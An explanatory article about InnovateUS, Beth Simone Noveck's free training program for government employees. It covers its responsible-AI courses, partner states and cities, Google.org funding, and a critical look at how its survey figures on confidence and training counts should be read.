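# InnovateUS: Beth Simone Noveck's program to train public servants in responsible AI use

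## What is InnovateUS, and what do its AI courses teach?

InnovateUS is a free training program for people who work in government. It offers recorded online courses and live workshops, most prominently on generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code from plain-language instructions. The program is part of the Burnes Center for Social Change at Northeastern University and is funded by philanthropy. In October 2026, it said it had trained more than 250,000 people. Its AI courses teach what InnovateUS calls responsible use, which means choosing tasks that suit the technology, protecting data, checking the output, and staying accountable for the result.

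Beth Simone Noveck founded and directs the program. She trained as a lawyer and political theorist and is a professor at Northeastern, where she also heads the Burnes Center and the Governance Lab (GovLab), which studies how governments use technology and public input. According to The GovLab's *Beth Simone Noveck*, her public career began in the Obama White House, where she was deputy chief technology officer and led the Open Government Initiative. She later advised 10 Downing Street and sat on Chancellor Merkel's Digital Council. She also served as New Jersey's chief innovation officer and then as its first chief AI strategist. Her latest book is *Reboot: AI and the Race to Save Democracy* (2026).

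Noveck credits the idea for InnovateUS to the Canada School of Public Service, the Canadian federal government's college for civil servants. In *Reboot* (2026), a talk the school hosted for its staff and students, she said the United States has no such school and that InnovateUS was "entirely inspired from, copied from, plagiarized from" the Canadian one. Some of that is courtesy to her hosts. The parallel is also loose, since the Canada School is a government body that trains federal employees, while InnovateUS is a university project that works largely through states and cities. Still, her account explains why a university center is giving civil servants basic job training.

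### How InnovateUS designed the AI courses

InnovateUS is older than its AI curriculum. In January 2024, while its first AI course was still in preparation, it already described itself as a multi-state initiative for digital, data and community engagement skills. By then, the federal government had created demand for AI training in particular. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Public Professionals* (Valenta and Dorgelo, 2024) cites the AI Training Act of 2022, which required interactive AI training for many federal leaders and staff, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which told agencies to start or expand such training.

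InnovateUS then spent about two months asking people what the training should contain. Cristin Dorgelo, a former senior adviser at the White House budget office, and Blake Valenta, formerly of California's Office of Data and Innovation, led three meetings. They met with representatives of 11 state governments on December 4, 2023, with 19 federal departments, agencies and offices on January 11, 2024, and with 16 companies, universities and civic technology groups on January 30. Including other conversations, InnovateUS said it had heard from more than 100 "AI leaders."

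What they asked for was fairly concrete. According to Dorgelo and Valenta (2024), in *InnovateUS releases results of listening series on federal and state AI training*, participants wanted:

- one free or cheap foundation course that every employee could take, with a separate course for decision makers
- short modules that people could take at their own pace, with quizzes
- practice on real AI tools, using only public or made-up data
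- room for agencies to add their own modules, and completion records for employers
- updates as often as the technology required

An industry expert said "fingers on keyboard" practice makes the difference between success and failure. Another participant said employees have limited time for professional development, and mandatory compliance training takes up some of it.

The participants "universally agreed" that AI training was important and urgent, which is unsurprising because their jobs involved rolling out AI. One federal technology official said their own effort focused on "the willing" rather than the merely curious or the resistant. The consultation is therefore decent evidence of what training agencies wanted to give their staff, but weaker evidence of what a reluctant benefits clerk needed to learn.

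### The main course: *Responsible AI for Public Professionals*

The first version of InnovateUS's course, *Using Generative AI at Work*, ran for an hour and 45 minutes and had 24 short videos in seven modules. The course now has two parts, which InnovateUS's *AI Course Resources* lists as 35 and 32 minutes long, a little over an hour in total. Learners need no technical background. They watch captioned videos, fill in worksheets, take quizzes and receive a certificate when they finish.

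Part 1, "Using GenAI in Government", covers what the technology is and how it came to produce plausible text from its training data, then ten kinds of office work where a chatbot might help. InnovateUS's *Responsible AI for Public Professionals* lists most of them: drafting, brainstorming, proofreading, summarizing, role-playing, learning a new subject quickly, writing code and analyzing data. The examples come from real governments and include audio summaries in Boston and public-facing chatbots in Heidelberg, Germany, and Kelowna, Canada. Learners also get a framework for deciding which of their own tasks suit GenAI.

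The courses teach a five-part formula for writing prompts, the instructions a user types into an AI tool. The parts are Instruction, Role, Context, Format and Example. For example, a city clerk could instruct the tool to write a road closure notice, assign it the role of a communications officer, and give the street, dates and detour as context. The clerk could also set the format as 100 words in plain English and paste in last year's notice as an example. Learners practice refining prompts like this in exercises and can use the worksheets to continue with their own work.

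Part 2, "Understanding Risks and Building Resilience", covers risks to individual users and to society. The three individual risks are loss of privacy, bias, and hallucination, which is when a model produces false statements in the same confident tone as true ones. The societal risks in the current version include copyright and deepfakes (fabricated but realistic images, audio or video). The original version also covered astroturfing (fake grassroots opinion) and dependence on privately owned platforms.

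The public outline of Part 2 lists topics, with "practical approaches" to each risk, but doesn't give the wording of the rules. The firmest guidance on data is in the outline for a sister course, InnovateUS's *Responsible AI for Public Sector Legal Professionals*. Government lawyers in that course learn to keep sensitive data separate, to use "walled gardens" (closed systems that keep an office's data apart from public tools), and to tell tasks that need a paid AI tool from those a free one can handle. They also learn about retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up passages in a chosen set of documents and the model then answers from them. InnovateUS presents this method as a way to protect privacy and improve reliability.

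Disclosure gets the least coverage. Neither part of the main course has a module on telling residents or colleagues that AI helped to write something, though the managers' course stresses transparency in general terms. This may matter less than it seems, because employees must also follow their own government's policy. The Georgia Technology Authority (2025), for example, described its InnovateUS training as aligned with the state's AI policy framework, and Noveck said there that she wanted staff to know when to use AI and when not to. Still, the course works best in places that already have clear rules, and employees whose agencies have none will finish it with good habits but some unanswered questions.

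### A caseworker and a client file

A caseworker at a state human services agency might want a chatbot to summarize a 60-page client file before a review meeting the next day.

The first step is to decide whether the task is suitable. Summarizing is one of the ten uses in Part 1, so the type of task passes, but the purpose of the summary matters more. Helping the caseworker find their way around the file is a modest use. The stakes are higher if a supervisor will read the summary instead of the file before cutting off a benefit. In the 2024 consultation, a federal official asked for the course to warn early about uses like this that affect people's rights or safety.

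The client's data may rule out the plan. The file holds a name, an address, probably a Social Security number and a diagnosis. The original course covered protecting sensitive information, and privacy is the first risk in Part 2. North Carolina's *State Employee Tips for Using Generative AI*, which is separate from InnovateUS, explicitly says never to enter personally identifiable information into a public tool, because "anything you enter becomes public". That overstates what happens to a prompt if taken literally, but it is a safe working assumption. Deleting the client's name wouldn't be enough, since a diagnosis, a town and three children's ages can identify a family. The caseworker can go on only if the agency provides a closed tool that it has approved for client records. Otherwise, the caseworker reads the file without AI and can practice the technique on an invented client.

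If there is an approved tool, the caseworker now writes a prompt with the five components. The instruction is to summarize the file in date order, and the role is assistant to a caseworker. The context is tomorrow's review and the three questions it has to settle. The format is one page, with a page number after every statement to make the next step possible. The example is a good summary of a fictional case.

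That step is checking the summary against the file. A hallucinated fact, such as an invented missed appointment, is easy to catch when the summary cites a page, because the caseworker can see that the page doesn't mention it. Omissions are harder to catch. If the summary leaves out a protective order, no page citation will reveal the gap, and the only sure way to find it is to read the file, which is the work the caseworker hoped to avoid. A sensible compromise is to verify every date, amount and allegation in the summary, then go through the file separately for the few items that would change the decision. This still saves time, but much less than one might expect from a demonstration video.

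The caseworker should also check the summary for bias, which tends to appear in the adjectives. For example, the model may describe a client who missed two buses as "uncooperative." North Carolina tells staff to note clearly when AI has substantially drafted something, which would include a summary that goes into the record. The caseworker remains responsible for the summary, no matter who or what wrote the first draft.

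### Courses for managers, lawyers, buyers and public engagement

The consultation had asked for separate training for decision makers, and InnovateUS has offered it under three names. It began as "Scaling AI in Your Organization", which had 21 videos according to Silverman's *InnovateUS launches Responsible AI for Public Professionals*, and was then renamed "Building AI That Works". It is now called *Responsible AI for Public Organizations* and is again in two parts. Part 1 takes 47 minutes. It explains the main types of machine learning and how generative AI differs from them, then shows managers how to find problems AI might help with, choose among them, and run a pilot before a wider launch.

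Part 2 takes an hour and eight minutes and covers data quality, staffing and risk. It is built around the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. The framework sorts an organization's work on AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The module also uses real failures as cases. The reading list that InnovateUS publishes with the course includes false fraud charges against unemployment claimants in Michigan, a Dutch welfare fraud system that a court found violated human rights, and an Amazon recruiting tool that was biased against women. All three involve software that scores or sorts people. They are good cases for managers, and they show harms that the main course has less occasion to discuss because it focuses on one employee using one chatbot.

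Besides its data rules, the lawyers' course teaches legal offices to design small AI projects and write their own acceptable-use policy. InnovateUS says the course's demonstrations are consistent with guidance from the American Bar Association. InnovateUS made its hour-long procurement course, *AI for Public Sector Procurement*, with the nonprofit Partners for Public Good and with support from the national association of state procurement officials. It teaches buyers to use AI for document review, market research and spending analysis, and to work with legal, IT and finance colleagues on the risks. Three live sessions accompanied the course in September and October 2026.

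Public engagement is the topic closest to Noveck's own research. InnovateUS's *Designing Democratic Engagement with AI*, offered in partnership with the GovLab, has 12 short modules on consulting residents. The first modules cover why to do it, how to plan it and what a realistic goal is. Noveck has also taught a workshop on the subject with Danielle Allen of Harvard, built around a nine-step checklist. InnovateUS's *At-your-own pace online courses* also lists courses on human-centered design, open justice, general innovation skills and using AI to quickly find proven solutions to public problems.

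The live workshops change faster than the rest of the program. Each is free, online and an hour long, and many belong to a series. InnovateUS's *Workshop Series* for autumn 2026 included sessions on public communication, cybersecurity for non-experts and building software in-house, as well as a weekly "Prompting Lab" where participants bring real tasks. Recorded series cover public health, human services, legal practice, energy use, and predictive AI, including when it fails.

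The workshops also give more room to doubters than the courses do. One autumn series is about treating workers as partners in AI adoption, and its speakers include the president of a union local. In December 2026 the psychologist and former congressman Brian Baird is leading three unrecorded discussions called *What aren’t we talking about when we talk about AI*, with no presentations and no aim of consensus. Participants may use a pseudonym, which could protect civil servants who think their boss's AI project is a mistake.

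### Chatbot lessons and AI agents

InnovateUS planned its AI curriculum in early 2024, when using AI at work mostly meant typing a request and reading the answer. Many people now use agents, which InnovateUS defines as systems that can retrieve information, use tools and carry out several steps on their own. Has the training kept up?

The recorded courses mostly have not kept up, as far as their published descriptions show. The current outline of the main course has no module on agents, and the catalog has no self-paced course on them. The reading list for Part 1 still cites Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and a 2023 essay by the business professor Ethan Mollick. The videos may be more current than the reading list, and InnovateUS has reworked the course at least once, splitting, shortening and retitling it. But the people it consulted had asked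 it to plan for frequent updates, and they meant more than changes to the length and title.

InnovateUS's workshops now cover AI agents. *Working with AI Agents in the Public Sector* runs for four one-hour sessions between November 16 and December 14, 2026. The first was on how agents differ from chatbots and ordinary automation, and the second was on reusable workflows for recurring work such as research and permitting. The third, on December 7, is about helping staff adopt them. The last is on reliability, privacy, human oversight and accountability, and Vermont's chief data and AI officer, Josiah Raiche, is among those taking part. One stated goal is to recognize when a simpler tool would do.

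In the series, InnovateUS lists preparing case files among the early government uses of agents. With a chatbot, the caseworker decides what to paste in and reads the result before anything happens. An agent might open the records system itself, gather documents from three databases, write the summary and update the client's status. Privacy then depends on what the agent has permission to open, which is usually decided by the agency's IT staff and not the caseworker. Checking the output is also too late if the agent has already acted, for example by sending a letter. The habits from the main course still help, but they are suited to work where a person reviews every step, and agents are useful largely because they can do some steps without that review.

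For now, what an employee learns about agents depends on whether they come across the courses or the workshops. The State of Maryland's *AI Training* catalog, for instance, offers staff all four parts of the two general InnovateUS courses through the state's own learning system, and nothing specifically on agents. It mentions the weekly workshops, but employees have to find the right one themselves.

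## Which governments use InnovateUS, and who pays for it?

Maryland's arrangement is fairly typical. InnovateUS mostly reaches employees through a partnership with their employer, which pays nothing for the courses and decides how strongly to promote them. The announcements collected in InnovateUS's *Upskilling the Public Sector* include statewide programs in Ohio (December 2024) and Alabama (April 2026), and one for the Maryland attorney general's office, which adopted the lawyers' course in April 2026. Cities and counties have also joined, including Indianapolis and Marion County in February 2025 and Salt Lake City in November 2025. In June 2026, Alexandria announced free training for all city employees.

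### What a partner government gets

Pennsylvania signed its agreement with InnovateUS in December 2024. According to the state's announcement, *Shapiro Administration Announces Agreement with InnovateUS to Train Commonwealth Employees*, InnovateUS supplies free, self-paced courses, and the state offers them through its own software for delivering and tracking staff training.

Other governments send staff to a page that InnovateUS builds for them. The *District of Columbia AI Learning Hub*, for example, includes the two parts of the main course and a calendar of live workshops. Georgia has a similar hub.

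Partners also tie the courses to their own AI rules. Georgia requires staff to label all AI-generated content and check it for accuracy, hallucinations and bias. The Georgia Technology Authority's *New AI training helps employees use technology with confidence and care* (2025) presents the courses as a way to put those rules into practice. The main course has no module on disclosure, though, so the state probably has to teach employees the labeling rule itself.

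### New Jersey: a policy, a chatbot and a course

InnovateUS builds on a program created in New Jersey, as Noveck wrote in an article reprinted in the Burnes Center for Social Change's *The Burnes Center Quarterly Report* (2023). She was leading InnovateUS and holding her New Jersey posts when the state issued its AI policy and launched the course. The training was free, but New Jersey's enthusiasm for it isn't an independent assessment. To a lesser degree, the same is true of Pennsylvania, which by July 2023 was one of five states that governed InnovateUS, along with California, Colorado, Maine and New Jersey.

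In November 2023, New Jersey announced a policy encouraging state employees to use generative AI as long as they disclosed its use appropriately, fact-checked its output and kept confidential data out of it. The state's Office of Innovation and InnovateUS made an explainer video to go with the policy and promised fuller training in 2024, according to the State of New Jersey's *Governor Murphy Announces New Policy to Promote State Employees’ Responsible Use* (2023).

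New Jersey introduced the training on July 3, 2024, along with the NJ AI Assistant, a chatbot employees could practice on. The chatbot runs on the state's own infrastructure and doesn't use state data to train an outside company's model. The course was voluntary, according to *Governor Murphy Unveils AI Tool For State Employees and Training Course* (State of New Jersey, 2024). By August, more than 4,000 employees had learned to use AI through the course, according to the state.

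A year after the launch, 15,000 employees, over 20 percent of the state workforce, had used the assistant. They had entered more than 500,000 prompts, according to the State of New Jersey's *New Jersey Named National Leader in AI Innovation in New Report* (2025). That is roughly 33 prompts per person, or less than one a week. Some employees probably used it heavily, while many probably tried it only once. The state put the cost at about $1 per user per month, compared with about $20 for a commercial license.

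In 2025 New Jersey replaced the original policy with a circular that added the course to its rules. The state told its agencies that all state employees "should take" *Responsible AI for Public Professionals* before using generative AI at work. "Should" is weaker than "must", and in its instructions for the assistant, the state asks employees only to begin the course before they use the tool.

The circular is stricter about data. New Jersey employees may enter sensitive personal information only into a state-approved tool, for a legitimate business purpose, and with approval from their agency's chief information officer. An agency needs clearance from the state's chief technology officer to use software that recommends whether to approve an application, even if a person reviews each recommendation.

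### Which governments require the training?

Pennsylvania employees must complete the training before they can use Microsoft Copilot Chat or ChatGPT Enterprise, the two chatbots the state provides. In February 2026, Washington, DC, Mayor Muriel Bowser made training mandatory for all District employees and contractors. They have 90 days from notification to complete it, according to the DC Office of the Chief Technology Officer's *DC Becomes First Major U.S. City to Require Responsible AI Training* (2026). Maryland offers the courses to all state staff except contingent workers, and Georgia announced its program without making it mandatory.

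Pennsylvania's approach trains people just before they use what they learn. But an employee who already uses a free chatbot on a personal phone doesn't need the state's license and may never take the course. DC's requirement covers that person, though it also takes about an hour from people who may have no use for AI in their jobs.

It may take them less time than that. The District directs staff to "Using GenAI in Government", which is Part 1 of the main course and takes 35 minutes. The District's learning hub also offers Part 2, but the announcement of the requirement doesn't mention it. If the requirement stops at Part 1, an employee can comply with a rule about responsible use without taking the half of the course about risks.

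### What does "trained" mean?

InnovateUS had trained just over 4,500 people by July 2023, when its AI teaching consisted of workshops and a 13-minute video tutorial. The total passed 40,000 by October 2024 and 250,000 by October 2026.

The latest figure, 250,000 public servants trained, comes from Lee Rainie and Gregory Porumbescu's *From Curiosity to Capability*, a post on Reboot Democracy, a blog affiliated with InnovateUS. The full headline describes them all as trained "on AI", but the total in the text covers courses and workshops in AI, human-centered design and data analysis, so some may never have taken an AI course. AI training probably accounts for most of the growth, since the large partnerships since 2024 have been for AI courses.

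Rainie and Porumbescu give the total without explaining whether "trained" means enrolled, attended or finished, or whether someone who takes two courses and a workshop counts once or three times.

Pennsylvania's count of employees who "participated" in InnovateUS training seems to include everyone who signed up, of whom about 27 percent had finished. The state's *Timeline of AI Milestones* reports that over 5,000 employees had participated by October 2025. *Shapiro Administration Expands Artificial Intelligence Collaboration with Carnegie Mellon University*, which the state published at around the same time, reports that over 1,500 had completed the training and another 4,100 were enrolled.

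More than 3,000 employees had completed the training by April 2026, and StateScoop reported that another 6,500 were enrolled, so about 32 percent of the combined total had finished. Some of the others were presumably partway through.

If InnovateUS counted enrollments and 30 percent of people finished, 250,000 trained would mean about 75,000 completions. This is an illustration, not an estimate. Many of those counted attended live workshops, which have no comparable measure of completion, and completion rates should be higher where the training is mandatory. The plausible range is wide, and InnovateUS could narrow it by stating whether its total counts enrollments or completions.

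The same uncertainty affects the counts for individual governments. Rainie and Porumbescu report 32,981 workers trained in DC, 29,000 in Indiana and 28,000 in Ohio. Together they make up about a third of the national total.

The three counts come without workforce totals, and the right totals for DC and Indiana are unclear. DC's requirement covers contractors and people with school-system logins, so dividing by the number of District employees would overstate coverage. Indiana's figure might include city and county staff, since Indianapolis and Marion County have their own partnership. New Jersey's share can be estimated. If 15,000 assistant users were over 20 percent of its workforce, the state had fewer than 75,000 employees, and the 4,000 trained by August 2024 were a little over 5 percent of them, a respectable share for a voluntary course in its second month.

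### Who pays

Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, has announced $7 million for InnovateUS. The first $2 million came in 2023 and was meant to reach 50,000 government workers in at least 15 states over three years. Noveck wrote in *Google.org support to train more government workers in digital skills* that the money would help launch several courses, including *Responsible AI for Public Professionals*. Google also offered unpaid help from its designers and user researchers, and access to Google Career Certificates, its job-skills courses. The Henry Luce Foundation and the Rockefeller Foundation were also funding InnovateUS by then.

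The other $5 million followed in October 2024, as part of $15 million in grants for AI training in government. The remaining $10 million went to the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works with the federal government. Dahut (2024), in *Google.org announces $15 million in AI training grants for the government workforce*, set InnovateUS a target of more than 100,000 workers in over 30 states. That comes to less than $50 per worker, and some of the money was for a separate program in which students build digital services for governments. For comparison, Noveck noted in 2023 that one federal leadership course cost $2,200 per person. The two are hardly equivalent, but InnovateUS training is free, which is an obvious reason for a state training office to choose it.

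The training does use government staff time. If all 32,981 people in the DC count took the 35-minute course, they spent about 19,000 working hours on it.

The newest grant is federal and pays for training the public instead of government staff. The Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS), a federal agency that funds libraries and museums, describes the project in *New Jersey State Library*. The New Jersey State Library will work with InnovateUS, the Montana State Library and the Hawai'i State Public Library System to teach residents about AI and encourage them to take part in civic life. The GovLab announced the grant in September 2026 as a three-year project that combines free mobile lessons with library programs. IMLS's description doesn't include a dollar amount.

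### Does it matter that Google funds the training?

Karen Dahut, who announced Google's $5 million grant, was chief executive of Google Public Sector, the division that sells AI to governments. New York State employees take InnovateUS courses and also use AI Pro, an assistant that GovTech describes as powered by Google's Gemini. In April 2026 the state began extending AI Pro to its entire workforce, according to the governor's announcement as reposted by Public Personnel Law (2026). Google is thus paying to make its customers' employees more comfortable with the kind of product it sells, which would be a conflict of interest even if nobody at the company read the course scripts.

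When it announced the grant, InnovateUS said it keeps "full and sole control" over its course and workshop content, without influence from funders (Silverman 2024, *InnovateUS expands free, online AI training for public sector with Google.org support*). Noveck had also written that InnovateUS licenses its content openly, which lets other governments adapt it and makes a hidden sales pitch harder to sustain. These safeguards are reasonable, but the promise of independence is InnovateUS's own and covers only the content it creates, not the career certificates, which Google makes and which both grants included access to.

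The training shows little sign of steering governments toward Google's products. Pennsylvania gives its trained employees tools from Microsoft and OpenAI, DC offers Microsoft Copilot Chat, and New Jersey built its own assistant. Of these four governments, only New York chose Google's Gemini, and the announcements don't connect that choice to the courses.

A funder that sells AI might prefer lessons on how to use AI over lessons on whether to use it or how to avoid depending on the companies that supply it. The original description of the main course mentioned dependence on privately owned platforms, but the current one doesn't.

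InnovateUS has since shortened the course, which is a more likely explanation than Google's influence. Google's first grant helped pay for the original course, which included the topic, and the new description also leaves out astroturfing. The videos may still cover the topic. If they don't, InnovateUS should put it back, because governments are now signing up whole workforces for commercial AI tools and their staff should know what it would take to switch.

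## What do the data show about the effect of the training?

Most of the evidence comes from InnovateUS itself, which surveys learners before and after a course. People who finish report that they know more about AI and feel more confident using it. InnovateUS hasn't yet published data on whether they then work differently or whether residents get better service.

The Observatory of Public Sector AI, InnovateUS's research arm, analyzes the answers. Its launch announcement, which The Living Library reposted as *Launching the Observatory of Public Sector AI*, sets out the hypothesis that the right investments in public employees' skills can measurably improve government performance and, eventually, outcomes for residents. The Observatory planned to test each step, from the skills people start with to the tasks they use AI for and the effects on their work. It promised a first report in spring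 2026 and published *From Curiosity to Capability* on October 20.

### Who answered, and what they said

According to *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026), the report draws on 106,300 pre-course and 67,002 post-course responses from June 2024 to May 2026. The report's subtitle refers to 250,000 public servants, but even the larger survey has fewer than half that many responses. The number of people may be lower still, since someone who took two courses could have answered twice. The GovLab says the data come from surveys in introductory courses. Respondents were volunteers and don't represent the whole government workforce.

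Before their first course, 51 percent of participants had never used generative AI, and another 14 percent had tried it only outside work. That leaves about 35 percent who had used it on the job. The most common reason non-users gave was that it didn't apply to their role (28 percent). Another 23 percent said they didn't know how to use it, and 19 percent weren't sure they were allowed to.

Some of the 28 percent probably underestimate what AI could do for them. McCue (2026) reports in *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials’ AI Use* that participants who knew less about AI were unaware of uses beyond writing reports and summarizing files. But others may be right that AI could do little for them. A corrections officer who spends the shift on a cell block has little to draft, and a course that persuades that officer to use a chatbot hasn't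 necessarily improved anything.

A course can't do much for the 19 percent if their employers have no AI policy. At its launch, the Observatory said organizational obstacles shaped adoption "far more than skill alone." Respondents across agencies had cited inconsistent guidance, uncertainty about what was allowed and limited access to tools.

The October figures don't clearly support the phrase "far more." Among non-users, not knowing how to use AI was slightly more common than not knowing whether it was allowed. Both findings could be true if rules and access matter more to people who already want to use AI, but the Observatory would need to report users' and non-users' obstacles separately to show this.

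Other research does suggest that clear rules matter. *Generative AI Experimentation in Government*, a paper in the OECD's library that covers official guidelines in 14 countries, concludes that fragmented, uneven guidance leads to excessive caution in some places and inconsistent practice in others. In an international survey by the research firm Public First, 91 percent of public servants in countries with clear guidance and backing felt confident using AI, and far fewer did where rules and support were unclear. The two groups of countries may differ in other ways, such as how long their governments have been buying AI tools.

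### How much did confidence rise?

The GovLab calls the gains in reported knowledge and confidence "encouraging." Blake writes that participants, particularly beginners, reported "notable improvements" in their ability to picture practical uses of AI. Neither gives a figure for the size of the gains. Beginners have the most room to improve on a survey scale, so their larger gains don't necessarily mean the course suits them best.

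New York State gave 1,200 employees InnovateUS courses and access to AI Pro, the state's Gemini-based assistant. It reported that their overall confidence in using AI rose by 36 percent, according to Government Technology's *After Pilot, NYS Expands Staff AI Training to Over 100,000*. Depending on how confidence was measured, that could mean a rise from 2.5 to 3.4 on a five-point scale, or from 50 to 68 percent of participants feeling confident.

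Confidence is also an odd way to judge a course on responsible use. In their post on Reboot Democracy, Rainie and Porumbescu describe a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, who had no AI training and used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court. The worker pasted in confidential family details and didn't notice that the output understated signs of danger. More confidence wouldn't have helped, and a good course might have made this worker more hesitant, which would look like a failure if the survey asked only about confidence.

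The Observatory's agenda includes ethical reasoning and how workers judge the accuracy and bias of AI output. Asking learners to find the errors in a flawed summary would measure that judgment better than asking them how well they would do.

### The missing post-course answers

The post-course survey has 63 responses for every 100 to the pre-course survey. Some of the people missing from the post-course survey presumably quit the course, while others finished it but skipped the survey. Some may still have been taking the course in May 2026.

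Suppose the share of learners who feel confident rises by 30 percentage points among those who answer both surveys. If everyone else gained nothing, the average gain for all who started would be 0.63 × 30, or about 19 points. This is pessimistic, since someone who watched half the videos probably learned something. A reasonable guess is between 19 and 30 points, so missing answers alone wouldn't eliminate a large gain.

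The problem is worse if InnovateUS compared everyone who answered before the course with everyone who answered after it. The people who stay may have been more confident to begin with. For example, imagine 100 learners, of whom 40 feel confident at the start:

| | Learners | Confident before | Confident after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answered both surveys | 63 | 32 | 38 |
| Answered only the first | 37 | 8 | Unknown |
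| Everyone who started | 100 | 40 | Unknown |

Among the 63 people who stayed, six more feel confident after the training than before, a gain of about 10 points. If the other 37 gained nothing, the gain for the whole group is 6 points. Comparing the two surveys as a whole gives a larger apparent gain of 20 points, from 40 percent confident before to 60 percent after (38 of 63).

Matching each person's answers from before and after the training removes the false part of the gain. The launch announcement said the Observatory would use "matched pre- and post-training assessments." Civic Tech Field Guide's *Observatory of Public Sector AI* describes the data as anonymized, but a code can link two questionnaires without revealing a name. The public summaries of the first report don't say whether the gains come from matched answers. InnovateUS should state this next to every figure it gives for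 confidence, along with the number of matched pairs.

Matching still leaves out the people who left, and the pre-course survey may not include everyone who signed up. In Pennsylvania, only about a third of the employees who had enrolled or finished by April 2026 had completed the training, well below 63 percent. One likely reason is that people who enroll but never open the course don't answer its first survey. A state that wants to know how much its whole workforce has learned needs to count them too.

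### From confidence to better services

The first report measures reported confidence and intended use, and according to Blake it acknowledges that it doesn't measure sustained use or effects on services. The difference is easier to see with the caseworker who wants to summarize a client file:

| Outcome | What it would mean for the caseworker | Did the first report measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Feels able to summarize a file with AI | Yes, by self-report |
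| Intention | Plans to use AI for suitable files | Yes, by self-report |
| Changed work | Still does so months later, in an approved tool, and checks the result | No |
| Better services | Clients get faster or more accurate decisions | No |

Each step can fail. The caseworker may leave the course planning to use AI and find that the agency has no approved tool. Or the summaries may save an hour that goes into other paperwork, so clients notice no difference.

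The Observatory plans to contact learners again after three to six months to find out whether their skills last, change how they work and spread to colleagues. It also collects workers' own reports of improved workflows, which it hopes to combine later with agencies' performance data. These follow-ups would be a big improvement, although some learners won't reply, and those who have stopped using AI have little reason to.

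Agencies may not have the performance data, either. Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026) found that states were moving quickly on AI policies and experiments but were "not yet systematically measuring impact." InnovateUS can't link its training to faster benefit decisions if an agency doesn't track how AI affects those decisions.

Rainie and Porumbescu acknowledge that the effect on services is an unanswered question, and call it the Observatory's next challenge. But in the same post they write that early evidence suggests InnovateUS is "already succeeding" in closing the learning gap, and then give the number of people trained in three places. Those numbers show that governments want the courses, but not whether the courses are closing the gap.

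### Pennsylvania's 95 minutes

Rainie and Porumbescu also cite a pilot in Pennsylvania as evidence that trained workers report benefits. Over a year, 175 employees from 14 agencies used ChatGPT Enterprise, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration’s Generative AI Pilot*. Of these employees, 48 percent had never used ChatGPT before. More than 85 percent described the experience as somewhat or very positive, and participants reported saving an average of 95 minutes on days they used AI.

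People often cite the 95-minute saving without saying that it applies only to days when a worker used the tool. StateScoop reported a saving of eight hours per week for each worker, which would require everyone to use the tool on all five working days. Someone who used it one day a week would save about an hour and a half.

In a larger British trial, more than 20,000 civil servants used AI tools for three months and saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to Workplace Journal's *Government AI trial cuts nearly two weeks of admin time per year* (2025). The two results may be closer than they look, because if the British average covers every working day, Pennsylvania's employees would match it by using ChatGPT on about 1.4 days a week.

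Pennsylvania's figure is also the employees' own estimate. People are not very good at guessing how long a task would have taken without a tool, and they may leave out the time they spent fixing its mistakes. The state's results don't include a comparison group doing the same work without ChatGPT.

More importantly for InnovateUS, the pilot's results don't separate the effect of the training from that of the tool, because participants got both. An untrained group with the same software might have saved 80 minutes, or 95. Carnegie Mellon University's *Shapiro Unveils AI Pilot Program Results at Carnegie Mellon* dates the announcement of the pilot, a project with OpenAI, to February 2024. Pennsylvania signed its agreement with InnovateUS ten months later, so InnovateUS's courses may have contributed little to the result.

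New York's pilot is more relevant because it did use them. Before it began, 87 percent of participants had had no AI training. Afterward, 90 percent said they understood AI better and 75 percent said AI Pro had saved them time. They entered 170,000 prompts, or about 140 each, compared with about 33 per person in the first year of New Jersey's assistant. But StateScoop reported that New York recruited volunteers, and they also received the training and the tool together, so they might have been keen enough to write many prompts without a course.

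### Is 51 percent typical of government workers?

Other surveys find more AI use than the Observatory does. Allwork.Space's *U.S. Government Workers Are Rapidly Embracing AI* (March 2026) reported a Gallup finding that 43 percent of public-sector employees use AI at work. The comparable Observatory figure is the 35 percent who had used generative AI on the job, not the 49 percent who had ever tried it. The gap of 8 percentage points is small, and Gallup asked about AI in general, not only generative AI.

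Timing probably explains part of it. The Observatory combined answers from two years in which AI use was growing quickly. If 60 percent of learners in the first year and 42 percent in the second had never used generative AI, the combined figure for two groups of equal size would be 51 percent, which would already be out of date. Publishing the results by quarter would fix this.

The Public First survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries found a much higher figure. More than 70 percent use AI, but only 18 percent think their governments use it effectively, according to ITIF's *Over 70 Percent of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026). The countries include the United States, India, Singapore and Saudi Arabia, so the total is weak evidence about AI use in a county office in Indiana. Google sponsored the survey and has also sponsored InnovateUS.

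The mix of jobs in a survey also affects how much AI use it finds. In a survey of American public employees, the Hoover Institution found that 71 percent of higher education staff used generative AI, while the share among groups such as social workers, corrections officers and judiciary staff ranged from 13 percent to zero. People in the same line of work differ, too. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used a nationally representative survey of all kinds of workers in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and found that in most occupations fewer than half use generative AI.

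The Observatory's 51 percent figure usefully describes InnovateUS's learners and suggests that a beginner's course suits many of them, but Blake goes too far in applying it to "more than half of U.S. government workers." The figure could be too high or too low for that wider group, because it depends on who signs up for an introductory course. Daily users of ChatGPT have little reason to take one, which would raise the share of beginners. People who think AI is irrelevant to their job may also stay away, which would lower it.

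### What controlled studies have found

Ideally, researchers would measure the effect of training by giving two randomly assigned groups the same AI tool and training only one. Most experiments on AI at work instead test whether the tool itself helps. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes randomized trials that compare workers encouraged to use generative AI with workers who have no access to it. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), for example, is a study of what happened when workers at 66 large firms got access to Microsoft's Copilot. These trials can't show whether a course helps people use the tool.

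Studies that do focus on training are often weaker. Gomes (2026), in *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, uses case studies of two Brazilian government units to argue that the main obstacle was a lack of training, not the technology. But Gomes developed the training method, and the case studies had no control group, so they can't rule out other explanations. Google's *AI Works* reports that a few hours of training doubled daily AI use in its pilots and that use remained high months later. This finding is closer to what InnovateUS hopes for because it is about behavior after the course. But Google sells AI, and more use doesn't mean better work.

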